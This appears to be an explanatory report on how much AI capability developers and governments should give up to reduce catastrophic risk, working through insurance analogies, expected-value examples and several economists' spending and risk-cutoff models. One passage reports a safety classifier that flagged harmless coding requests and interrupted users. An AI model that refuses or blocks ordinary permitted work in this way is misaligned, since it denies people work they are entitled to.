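# How Much AI Capability to Give Up to Insure Against Catastrophe

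## What does it mean to give up capability for safety?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and governments that regulate them, can often make a disaster less likely by accepting systems that do fewer things, arrive later or cost more to build. This report is about tail catastrophes, which are unlikely but so bad and so hard to reverse that they can dominate the decision even at low odds. Human extinction is the extreme case. Capability means what an AI system can usefully do, and the problem is how much of it to give up for a given reduction in the danger.

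A developer and a government face somewhat different problems when deciding how much capability to give up. Caution reduces the developer's own revenue, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A government has reason to count the harm to everyone, as well as the benefits everyone loses when useful technology is delayed.

### The forms the price takes

The simplest way to give up capability for safety is to put resources into safety instead. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released a powerful model called Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, in the month before launch the company moved staff from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working to safeguard it. Part of what Anthropic gave up was whatever those people would otherwise have built.

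A developer can also offer a weaker model. The Chinese company Moonshot did so in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing cyber-related material from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). That gap is a poor measure of how much legitimate use was lost, such as checking one's own software for flaws. Such work needs the same knowledge as an attack, so a single score can't separate that loss from the drop in dangerous ability that Moonshot wanted, which accounts for much of the gap.

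Fable 5 kept more of its ability, but a classifier, a program that screens requests, sends risky ones to more restricted responses. Anthropic conceded that a new version of the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding, and the founder of one software company said that customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interruptions. Anthropic had reduced them by September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The disruption a safeguard causes in its first weeks can therefore be a poor guide to how much it will cause a few months later.

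Developers can also give up capability by delaying a release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had no plans for a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and that a wide release of models in its class would have to wait for better safeguards. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison called the extra time for trusted security teams "a reasonable trade-off". Fable 5, a model of the same class, reached the public less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Proposals to slow the whole field would cause the same kind of delay on a far larger scale.

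A developer can also give up capability in a less visible way, by estimating the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous and stopping well short of it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, contains a commitment of this sort. Companies that sign it agree to define levels of risk, to include a safety margin when they judge whether a model's risks are acceptable, and not to proceed if they aren't. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that fail to draw out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The chapter doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

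Developers can often trade one of these losses for another. The code notes that measures targeted at one danger, such as reducing biological risks while preserving useful biomedical research, take more technical effort than blunt ones. A developer that makes this effort spends money to keep the capability. It therefore makes sense to group these losses under one name, usually the safety tax: the share of capability, money or time that a developer loses by building a system safely rather than as cheaply as possible.

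### How far the comparison with insurance goes

People who defend giving up capability for safety often call it insurance. The climate economist William Nordhaus similarly wrote that a sensible climate policy would include an "insurance premium" against large-scale risks. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, quotes this passage and adds that Nordhaus admits the difficulty of working out how big the premium should be.

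The economist Richard Zeckhauser writes in *The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics* that an insurance customer pays a small premium to receive benefits if an unlikely but costly event occurs. Giving up AI capability for safety is similar in that someone accepts a small certain loss because of a large uncertain one. A year without a fire doesn't show that the insurance premium was a waste, and the same reasoning applies to the capability given up.

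Judging an insurance premium starts with expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1 percent chance of losing a $200,000 house has an expected value of −$2,000. An insurer that charged exactly $2,000 would break even on average, so real insurers charge more to cover their costs. People buy insurance anyway, and the standard explanation is diminishing marginal utility, which means that each extra dollar tends to add less to a person's well-being than the one before it. A household pays the premium while it is comfortable and each dollar matters little, but an uninsured fire would take dollars that matter a great deal.

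Countries, unlike households, can usually spread ordinary losses over so many people that they can act as if only expected value mattered. When a loss is too large to spread, the same reasoning applies to a country as to a household. *The Precautionary Principle, Evidence-Based Medicine, and Decision Theory in Public Health Evaluation* applies this to health risks and argues that a country that can no longer absorb a loss will pay more than before for each unit of health it protects.

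The comparison with insurance is imperfect because most AI safety measures change the odds of a catastrophe and pay nothing after one, whereas fire insurance pays after a fire and leaves its odds unchanged. In 1972, Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its severity. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) restates this distinction. For a firm worried about hackers, firewalls and training against fraudulent emails are self-protection, while backups and recovery plans are self-insurance. If a loss of size L has probability p, the expected loss is p × L; self-protection reduces p and self-insurance reduces L. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the same terms to how countries pursue their security.

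Moonshot's data filtering is a form of self-protection, which means it makes an attack less likely but doesn't reduce the harm if one happens. Other precautions limit the damage. For example, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it when something goes wrong. It largely loses that option once it publishes the model's weights, the files that let other people run it. Extinction has to be prevented, because nobody can recover from it.

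Insurance compensates the owner of a house that burns down, but prevention offers no compensation if it fails. If a catastrophe happens despite the safeguards, the people who gave up capability for them have lost that capability and suffer the catastrophe as well. That is why a stronger dislike of risk does not automatically justify more prevention. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1985), whose result Chong reviews, found that greater risk aversion has a more robust effect on self-insurance than on self-protection. The case for a particular sacrifice therefore has to show that it lowers the probability of catastrophe by enough, as well as how frightening the catastrophe would be.

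There is also the matter of compensation. Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, studied things that money cannot replace, such as good health or the life of a child, and separated two ways of valuing them. Compensation, C, is the smallest payment that would leave the owner as well off after the loss as before it. Ransom, R, is the most that the owner would pay to prevent the loss. Write W for the owner's wealth, U₁ for well-being with the irreplaceable thing and U₀ for well-being without it. Then:

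U₀(W + C) = U₁(W)

U₀(W) = U₁(W − R)

C can be infinite, since there may be no sum for which a person would agree to die, but R is limited to what the person has. V, the value to use for small reductions in risk, lies between R and C for anything that people will pay more to keep as they grow richer. Cutting the probability of loss by one percentage point is worth about 0.01 × V, and V can be finite even when C is infinite.

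Nobody could compensate humanity for its extinction, but it doesn't follow that we should give up any amount of AI capability to reduce the risk. Cook and Graham's model covers one person's loss and assumes that fair insurance is available, so it can't be used to calculate how much humanity as a whole should give up. But the distinction between a loss that can't be compensated and a loss worth any sacrifice to avoid still applies.

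The assumption of fair insurance fails at global scale. Cook and Graham note that it requires a large group of insurers whose combined wealth is the same whether or not the loss occurs. A global catastrophe would ruin the insurers too. They borrow an example from Zeckhauser to show why a missing market matters. Suppose a town has one fire a year, which does $10,000 of damage, and renting a fire engine for $12,000 a year would prevent it. If the residents could pool the risk, the engine would be worth only $10,000 to them. Without fire insurance, they may sensibly pay the extra $2,000 to avoid the chance of bearing the whole loss alone. In a global catastrophe everyone bears the loss at once, so a society needs a different reason to pay extra, which is that the last things it loses are worth more to it than the first.

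Commercial insurance may still help with AI disasters that don't bankrupt insurers, but economists have long worried about moral hazard. McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser describe how people who have bought insurance take less trouble to prevent the loss. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that insurers can also improve safety, as they have in nuclear power by funding safety research, advising on prevention and enforcing private safety codes. It acknowledges, however, that accident statistics will be insufficient for catastrophes this rare, so insurers will have to model the causes instead. Whether insurance improves safety overall presumably depends on whether insurers make cover conditional on precautions and can check them.

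### Hazard, risk and deep uncertainty

A probability of catastrophe means little without a time period. Two people who both speak of "a 1 percent risk" may disagree widely if one means per year and the other means per century. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard of 1 percent a year gives a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent, over a decade and about 63 percent over a century.

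They may also differ in how much they trust the number. Farber distinguishes risk, where analysts can quantify probabilities with reasonable confidence, from deep uncertainty, where they can't. House fires are a risk in this sense, since insurers have records of many of them. Farber classes runaway AI as a deep uncertainty because it would be unprecedented.

A classic experiment shows that people prefer known odds to unknown ones. One urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and another holds both colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour they have to bet on. This is inconsistent as a matter of probability, because the second urn can't be less than half red and less than half blue at the same time. Farber nonetheless thinks that avoiding unknown odds can be reasonable outside the laboratory. If two models of a situation give completely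 different answers, probably nobody understands the situation, and the truth may lie outside both models.

### Four rules and one example

The right amount of prevention depends on the decision rule as well as on the facts. Chong shows this by comparing two decision-makers who face the same danger and the same costs. The first looks only at the loss at a fixed probability cut-off, and so ignores any disaster rarer than the cut-off. This decision-maker buys just enough self-protection to bring the disaster's probability below the cut-off, buys only self-insurance, or buys nothing. The second averages over the worst cases and may do best by combining self-protection with self-insurance.

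Much of the argument about AI centres on four decision rules. Maximising expected value means choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted average outcome. Maximin, the strict form of planning for the worst case, means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Robust control means choosing as if an opponent could worsen your probabilities but faced a penalty for moving them far from your best estimate. Keeping a safety margin means deliberately building some distance below the level you estimate to be dangerous.

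To compare all four on the same choice, suppose a decision-maker can develop AI at full speed, develop it with safeguards, or halt.

| Option | Value without a catastrophe | Probability of catastrophe | Probability in the base case | Value if catastrophe happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | p | 1% | −2,000 |
| Safeguarded development | 80 | p/4 | 0.25% | −2,000 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0% | does not arise |

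The numbers are illustrative, not measured. The points measure well-being rather than money, so they already account for diminishing marginal utility, and zero is the value of the world after a halt. The −2,000 is the value of the whole outcome if catastrophe happens, so it replaces the 100 or the 80. The probability p covers the entire period of the decision, not each year. Safeguards lower the value by 20 points and cut the probability of catastrophe by three quarters, which is 0.75 percentage points in the base case.

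Some of these simplifications favour one side. Setting the risk of a halt to zero makes halting look safer than it is, since rivals might carry on and a world without advanced AI has its own dangers. Giving catastrophe a finite value excludes the view that extinction is infinitely bad. The base case also uses a single figure for p, which someone facing deep uncertainty would say they do not have.

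## How much spending on safety does expected value support?

Expected value gives a definite answer to the three-option example, but a small change in the probability of catastrophe can reverse it. The three options are worth:

Full speed: 100(1 − p) − 2,000p = 100 − 2,100p

Safeguarded development: 80(1 − p/4) − 2,000(p/4) = 80 − 520p

Halt: 0

When p is 1 percent, full speed is worth 79 points and safeguarded development 74.8, so full speed has the higher expected value even though it is four times as likely to end in catastrophe. Safeguarded development is worth more once 80 − 520p is greater than 100 − 2,100p, which happens when p is above about 1.27 percent. A halt is worth more than safeguarded development only when 520p is greater than 80, or p is above about 15.4 percent.

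| Probability of catastrophe at full speed (p) | Full speed | Safeguarded development | Halt | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79 | 74.8 | 0 | Full speed |
| 2% | 58 | 69.6 | 0 | Safeguards |
| 5% | −5 | 54 | 0 | Safeguards |
| 20% | −320 | −24 | 0 | Halt |

The choice depends as much on how much capability the safeguards require giving up as on the odds of catastrophe. If those odds are 1 percent, this reduction in risk is worth giving up just under 16 points, but the safeguards require giving up 20. Even perfect safeguards that required giving up 20 points would have an expected value of only 80, compared with 79 for full speed. The choice also depends on how bad the catastrophe is. Full speed and safeguards have equal expected value if catastrophe is worth −2,560, so someone who thinks it 30 percent worse than the base case should choose the safeguards.

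### A rule for the share of GDP

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies expected value to a whole economy. Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked in 2024 whether AI development should go ahead. In this paper he assumes that it does, and calculates what share of its income a society should spend on making extinction less likely. The spending could be money for research or useful capability that people go without, as long as we can value that capability in dollars.

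In the model, a typical person has income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. V is the well-being the person can expect from the rest of life, and β discounts it because it comes later. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where u(c) is the well-being from consumption now. At the best x, the last dollar does as much good whether the person consumes it or spends it on safety:

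u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the well-being lost by consuming one dollar less, and the right side is the fall in extinction risk that the dollar buys, times the value of surviving. Now write s for the share of income spent on safety, so that x/c = s/(1 − s). Write η for the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives Jones's rule:

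s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c)c)

The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of remaining life relative to yearly consumption.

Jones puts rough numbers into the rule. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth around 180 years of consumption. He takes the risk to be 1 percent and guesses that the effectiveness is at least 0.01, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent of GDP. Jones called spending at least this much "likely optimal" in the January 2025 draft, but had softened this to "could be optimal" by March.

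### The calibrated model

Each extra dollar presumably buys less safety than the one before, but the rough figure treats effectiveness as fixed. Jones therefore builds a fuller model in which returns diminish and spending can remove only part of the risk. He solves it for one baseline set of assumptions and then for 10 million random combinations.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
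|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best level averages 8.1 percent across the simulations. It is at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent.

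These figures first appeared in the January draft, and Jones presented the same simulation results in August 2025. The abstract of the chapter Jones then published with the University of Chicago Press keeps the broader conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios, but omits the 15.8 and 8.1 percent figures. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) still reports an average slightly above 8 percent, with zero in about a third of the runs.

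Zero is the best answer when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Returns diminish, so if the first dollar isn't worth spending, no later one is. Jones writes the condition approximately as

ξ × T × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and WTP (willingness to pay) is the value of removing all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. By the time the danger arrives, a typical 40-year-old's remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so removing half of a 1 percent risk to it is worth 0.6 years. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is above 1. If spending were one-fifth as effective, or the risk were 0.1 percent, the result would fall below 1 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

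However, the baseline answer fails a simple check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. It reduces the risk of losing something worth 120 years of consumption by a third of a percentage point, a benefit of only 0.4 years. People would pay about four times what the extra safety was worth to them.

The model counts ten years of effect from the spending (T = 10) but only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years of lost consumption removes T from the condition, which leaves 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 (or 0.42 without Jones's approximation). Both figures are below 1, so under Jones's baseline assumptions the best level of spending is zero, as it would be in most of the simulations. Likewise, the rough figure is 1.8 percent of a single year's GDP, or about 0.18 percent a year if the spending continues for a decade.

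The corrected model still supports substantial spending at higher risks. With a ten-year horizon, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's result for a given risk now applies to a risk ten times as high. He finds that a risk of 0.5 percent supports spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year. After the correction, it takes a risk of 5 percent, a common figure in surveys of AI researchers, to support the same spending. Spending becomes worthwhile at a corrected threshold of about 2.4 percent. As in the three-option example, the threshold is in the low single digits, and reasonable people disagree about whether the risk is above or below it.

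### Covid and the price of a life

Jones introduces his argument with Covid. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP while limiting a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. The comparison is suggestive, but what a country gave up in an emergency isn't evidence of what it should have given up, and Jones concedes that there is little sense that the 4 percent was optimal. The pandemic was also short, so the loss is a poor guide to what people would accept every year for a decade.

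Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, also objects that Covid was clearly linked to individual deaths and the costs of fighting it were well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves. A country that pays to prevent extinction protects every country, which gives the others a reason not to pay.

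The $10 million figure has firmer support, but that support comes from much smaller risks. Economists estimate this value of a statistical life from what people pay for small reductions in their own chance of dying, often around 1 in 10,000, using purchases such as smoke alarms and the extra wages for dangerous jobs. Jones applies the result to a risk of 1 percent, a hundred times larger, and gets $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Most people could not pay that much in one year, however highly they valued their lives.

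Jones also has to assume that the loss of humanity is as bad as the sum of all the individual deaths. Chevalier accepts his central conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger, but she doubts that people's behaviour fits this assumption. Her test case is defence against asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She estimates, generously, that the United States has spent $3 billion on it, and guesses that this halved the risk of an impact that would devastate the country. Over ten years, that lowers each American's chance of dying by about 1.2 in 100,000. Across 340 million people, it prevents around 4,000 expected deaths, at roughly $0.75 million each. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million at which Jones values a life ten years from now.

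If $0.75 million were the right value, every estimate of willingness to pay in Jones's model would shrink by a factor of ten. But low spending may only mean that voters have trouble with very small probabilities. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence at all. I therefore treat the asteroid figure as a prediction of what governments will pay and only weak evidence of what they should pay.

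### What a dollar of safety spending buys

The effectiveness of spending is the least certain number in the calculation. Jones uses 0.01, which he marks with a question mark and Lashkari marks with two. The corresponding figure in the calibrated baseline is 0.275. Neither figure comes from data, yet the difference between them, a factor of about 27, explains most of the gap between 1.8 and 15.8 percent.

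Some people doubt that money can buy much safety. The economist Joshua Gans writes in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow the technology's improvement dramatically. If so, safety mostly requires giving up benefits of AI, a loss that Jones's model leaves out because it takes the growth of income as given. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten) suggests that a large influx of money might even do net harm, because many people who work on reducing the risk accuse each other of increasing it.

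Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, is more optimistic. He models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable systems. Moving computing power from customers to safety early on reduces the probability of catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent, or from 75 to 51 percent if the danger starts higher. The first reduction is 44 percent in proportional terms, compared with only 25 percent from spending a whole year of GDP in Jones's baseline. But Gan chose the effectiveness of safety research to calibrate the simulation, so we can't use his result to judge which of the two is closer to the truth.

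### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

None of this has relied on the interests of people not yet born. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports governments spending far more on preventing catastrophes than they do now, without counting those interests. They think arguments from the vast number of possible future people would demand sacrifices that voters would never accept.

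They propose a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They count as a catastrophe anything that kills at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9. If the programme lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of American lives saved is

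0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 181,500

At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth about $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7 percent a year reduces the value to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive.

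Most of these choices are cautious. The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand versions of the world and accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They think 0.5 points is more realistic. The programme would break even at about 0.06 points, so there is some room for error.

The argument for AI safety in particular is weaker, because only about $10 billion of Shulman and Thornley's programme goes to AI and most of the rest goes to pandemics. On their valuation, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. But in Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, removes a quarter of a 1 percent risk, so even the first $10 billion lowers it by only about 0.0001 percentage points. Shulman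 and Thornley's programme as a whole would have to be more than 20 times as effective per dollar as spending in that baseline.

For the first few billion dollars, I find the higher effectiveness more plausible. A young field still has cheap work to do, but Jones's curve assumes that the first billion achieves only slightly more than a billion spent after several trillion. His model is better suited to the question of whether a society should spend several percent of its GDP, though the doubts about what money can buy are much more serious at that scale.

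Counting future people raises the amount of spending that expected value supports. When Jones gives some weight to one future generation as large as the present population, the spending his baseline supports rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP a year. With all ten years of cost included, it rises from zero to about 5 percent. Shulman and Thornley are right that some spending is justified without concern for the future, but whether very large spending is worthwhile can depend on that concern.

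### Why fear of risk may not raise spending

Expected value ignores any dislike of risk beyond the diminishing value of money. A stronger dislike of risk does not necessarily raise spending on prevention, as Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (1984), the working paper behind their 1985 article.

Suppose someone with $100,000 might lose $50,000, and can pay $5,000 to make the loss less likely but not impossible. Paying lowers the least they could end up with from $50,000 to $45,000, because they might still suffer the loss. Someone who cared only about the worst outcome would refuse, while someone less fearful might gladly pay.

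Hofmann, in *Self‐Insurance, Self‐Protection, and Saving*, studies people who can also save for the future, and finds that the more risk-averse choose more prevention only if the loss is unlikely enough. Tail catastrophes are unlikely by definition, so risk aversion probably favours more prevention against them, though it might not at the probabilities of 25 or 75 percent in Gan's simulations.

Extinction also differs because nobody is left afterward to need the money spent on safeguards. In the three-option example, catastrophe is worth −2,000 with or without safeguards, so paying for them can't make the worst outcome worse. Extra risk aversion therefore always favors safeguards over full speed in that example, and enough of it would reverse full speed's narrow win at 1 percent. The 1984 result applies better to disasters that leave survivors who are poorer because they paid for prevention.

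### Current spending

Actual spending on AI safety is tiny next to Jones's figures. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists donations from charitable funders that add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, though many of its numbers are best guesses and some money is counted twice. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to the field in 2025 and is expected to give about $250 million in 2026.

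These totals leave out spending by governments and AI companies, such as the cost of the staff Anthropic moved onto safeguards before launching Fable 5. The companies' spending could well be larger than the donations. Even so, 1 percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion, about 170 times the expected donations for 2026. In his August 2025 slides, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion.

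Shulman and Thornley's budget is much closer to current spending. Their $10 billion for AI over a decade is $1 billion a year. Charities alone should spend more than that in 2026, although Shulman and Thornley were proposing additional spending by the US government.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025. That was around 500 times that year's safety donations. AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI* calculates from company filings that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent another $496.7 billion on buildings and equipment in the first nine months of 2026. The filings don't separate AI from other data centres.

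## How much risk of catastrophe are the benefits worth?

The expected-value comparison also works in reverse. Instead of asking what safety is worth, we can take the benefits of AI as given and ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be before they stopped being worth the risk. In the three-option example, full speed beats a halt as long as 100 − 2,100p is above zero, which means that p is below about 4.8 percent. More generally, write G for what success would add to a world without AI, and L for what a catastrophe would take away from it. Going ahead has the higher expected value when

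p < G/(G + L)

With G = 100 and L = 2,000, this gives 4.8 percent again. If success would add as much as a catastrophe would take away, the highest acceptable risk would be 50 percent. Serious estimates of this cutoff range from almost zero to 97 percent. They differ mainly because of disagreement about how to value the outcomes, and much less because of disagreement about what AI will do.

### Ten percent growth and a chance of extinction

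Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighed faster economic growth against extinction. He imagines a planner who can run a powerful AI system for T years. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and humanity faces a hazard of extinction, δ. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Humanity either dies out immediately or enjoys the higher consumption forever. The planner chooses T to maximise

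e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT)

The first factor is the chance of survival and the second is the well-being of the survivors, with death counting as zero. Running the system slightly longer gains g × u′(c)c and loses δ × u(c), so the planner carries on as long as

v(c) < g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c)

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000 a year. He assumes growth of 10 percent a year, five times the historical American rate, and a hazard of 1 percent a year, which he admits is made up, so g/δ is 10. As people get richer, v(c) rises, and the planner stops when it reaches 10.

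How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. Doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a half if γ is 1 (called logarithmic utility), a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3.

With logarithmic utility, v(c) rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold (e⁴ ≈ 55) for v(c) to rise from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With γ = 2, and today's consumption set to 1, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent. The planner therefore stops after 4.5 years and accepts a 4 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a chance of about 2 percent.

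The answers are also sensitive to the annual hazard. If it is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, and the planner never switches the system on, whatever γ is. If it is only 0.5 percent, a planner with logarithmic utility runs the system for 140 years and accepts a total risk of about 50 percent. The total risk is higher with the safer technology because the planner uses it for so much longer. With γ = 2, lowering the hazard to 0.5 percent raises the total risk only from about 4 to about 5 percent.

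### Why enormous wealth justifies so little risk

In Jones's second model, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never does. Adopting it carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without it, the economy grows at the ordinary 2 percent a year. Jones calculates the highest acceptable risk if AI raises growth to 10 percent, and if it brings a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite at once. He then repeats both calculations assuming that AI also halves the death rate.

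| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7 percent because well-being has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. With γ = 2, well-being equals 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never go above 7. Infinite wealth would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14 percent, if the alternative were staying at today's consumption forever. But ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of the same improvement. In Jones's model it delivers half, which lowers the cutoff to 7.1 percent.

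If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption is infinitely good and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that most economists use values above 1 anyway. That is reasonable, but it means γ is being chosen partly for the conclusion it produces. Someone who found 2 percent absurdly cautious could argue for a lower γ in the same way.

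When γ is 2, the growth forecast has little effect on the cutoff. Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 3.2 percent for growth of 5 percent and 6.3 percent for growth of 30 percent, a difference of about three percentage points. Changing γ from 2 to 1.01 at 10 percent growth moves the cutoff by thirty points. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the same pattern in a model where the danger rises with consumption: when γ is above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk however fast AI makes the economy grow, and faster growth makes much difference only when γ is 1 or below.

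Curvature also means that rich people should accept less risk than poor people. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would want to switch the system on at any hazard below 4 percent a year. The limit is about 1.7 percent for the average American and 0.8 percent for someone who consumes twice as much. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If so, their willingness to go ahead is weak evidence of what the public would accept.

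### Longer lives raise the cutoff again

An AI system that could make the economy grow by 10 percent a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The cutoff for γ = 3 then rises from 1.9 to 26.5 percent.

This happens because the ceiling on the value of wealth doesn't apply to longer life. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, on top of the 1 percent death rate, so a constant benefit of 1 a year has a total value of 1/0.02, or 50. With the lower death rate of 0.5 percent, it is worth 1/0.015, or about 67. A 75 percent chance of 67 is worth about 50, so the planner would accept a risk of about 25 percent for the medical gains even if AI made nobody richer.

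Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cutoff. When Jones lowers the discount rate, so that distant years count for more, the singularity cutoff for γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent because extinction is then a greater loss. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 91 percent because future generations live longer too. The second result depends heavily on the assumption that a world without AI never achieves the same medical progress. A patient planner would have good reason to seek that progress another way or wait for safer AI, and Jones acknowledges that waiting may be the best choice.

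### Bostrom's calculation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts years of life rather than wealth. He argues that developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. If that is right, caution leads to preventable deaths as well as lost wealth.

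His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

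(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent.

The general version allows for quality of life. With a constant yearly death rate m, a person can expect to live another 1/m years. Write m₀ and q₀ for the death rate and the quality of a year of life without superintelligence, and m₁ and q₁ for the same things after a successful launch. Launching is better when (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, or

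x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cutoff would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. Both are far above Jones's 2 to 7 percent for gains in wealth alone.

The 97 percent figure assumes that the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the next one. Bostrom relaxes this assumption in later models, which are mostly about when to launch, but the same changes can be made to the simple model. Discounting future years by 3 percent a year, his middle value, lowers the cutoff to 44 percent. Adding his middle estimate of how quickly extra years lose value lowers it to 35 percent.

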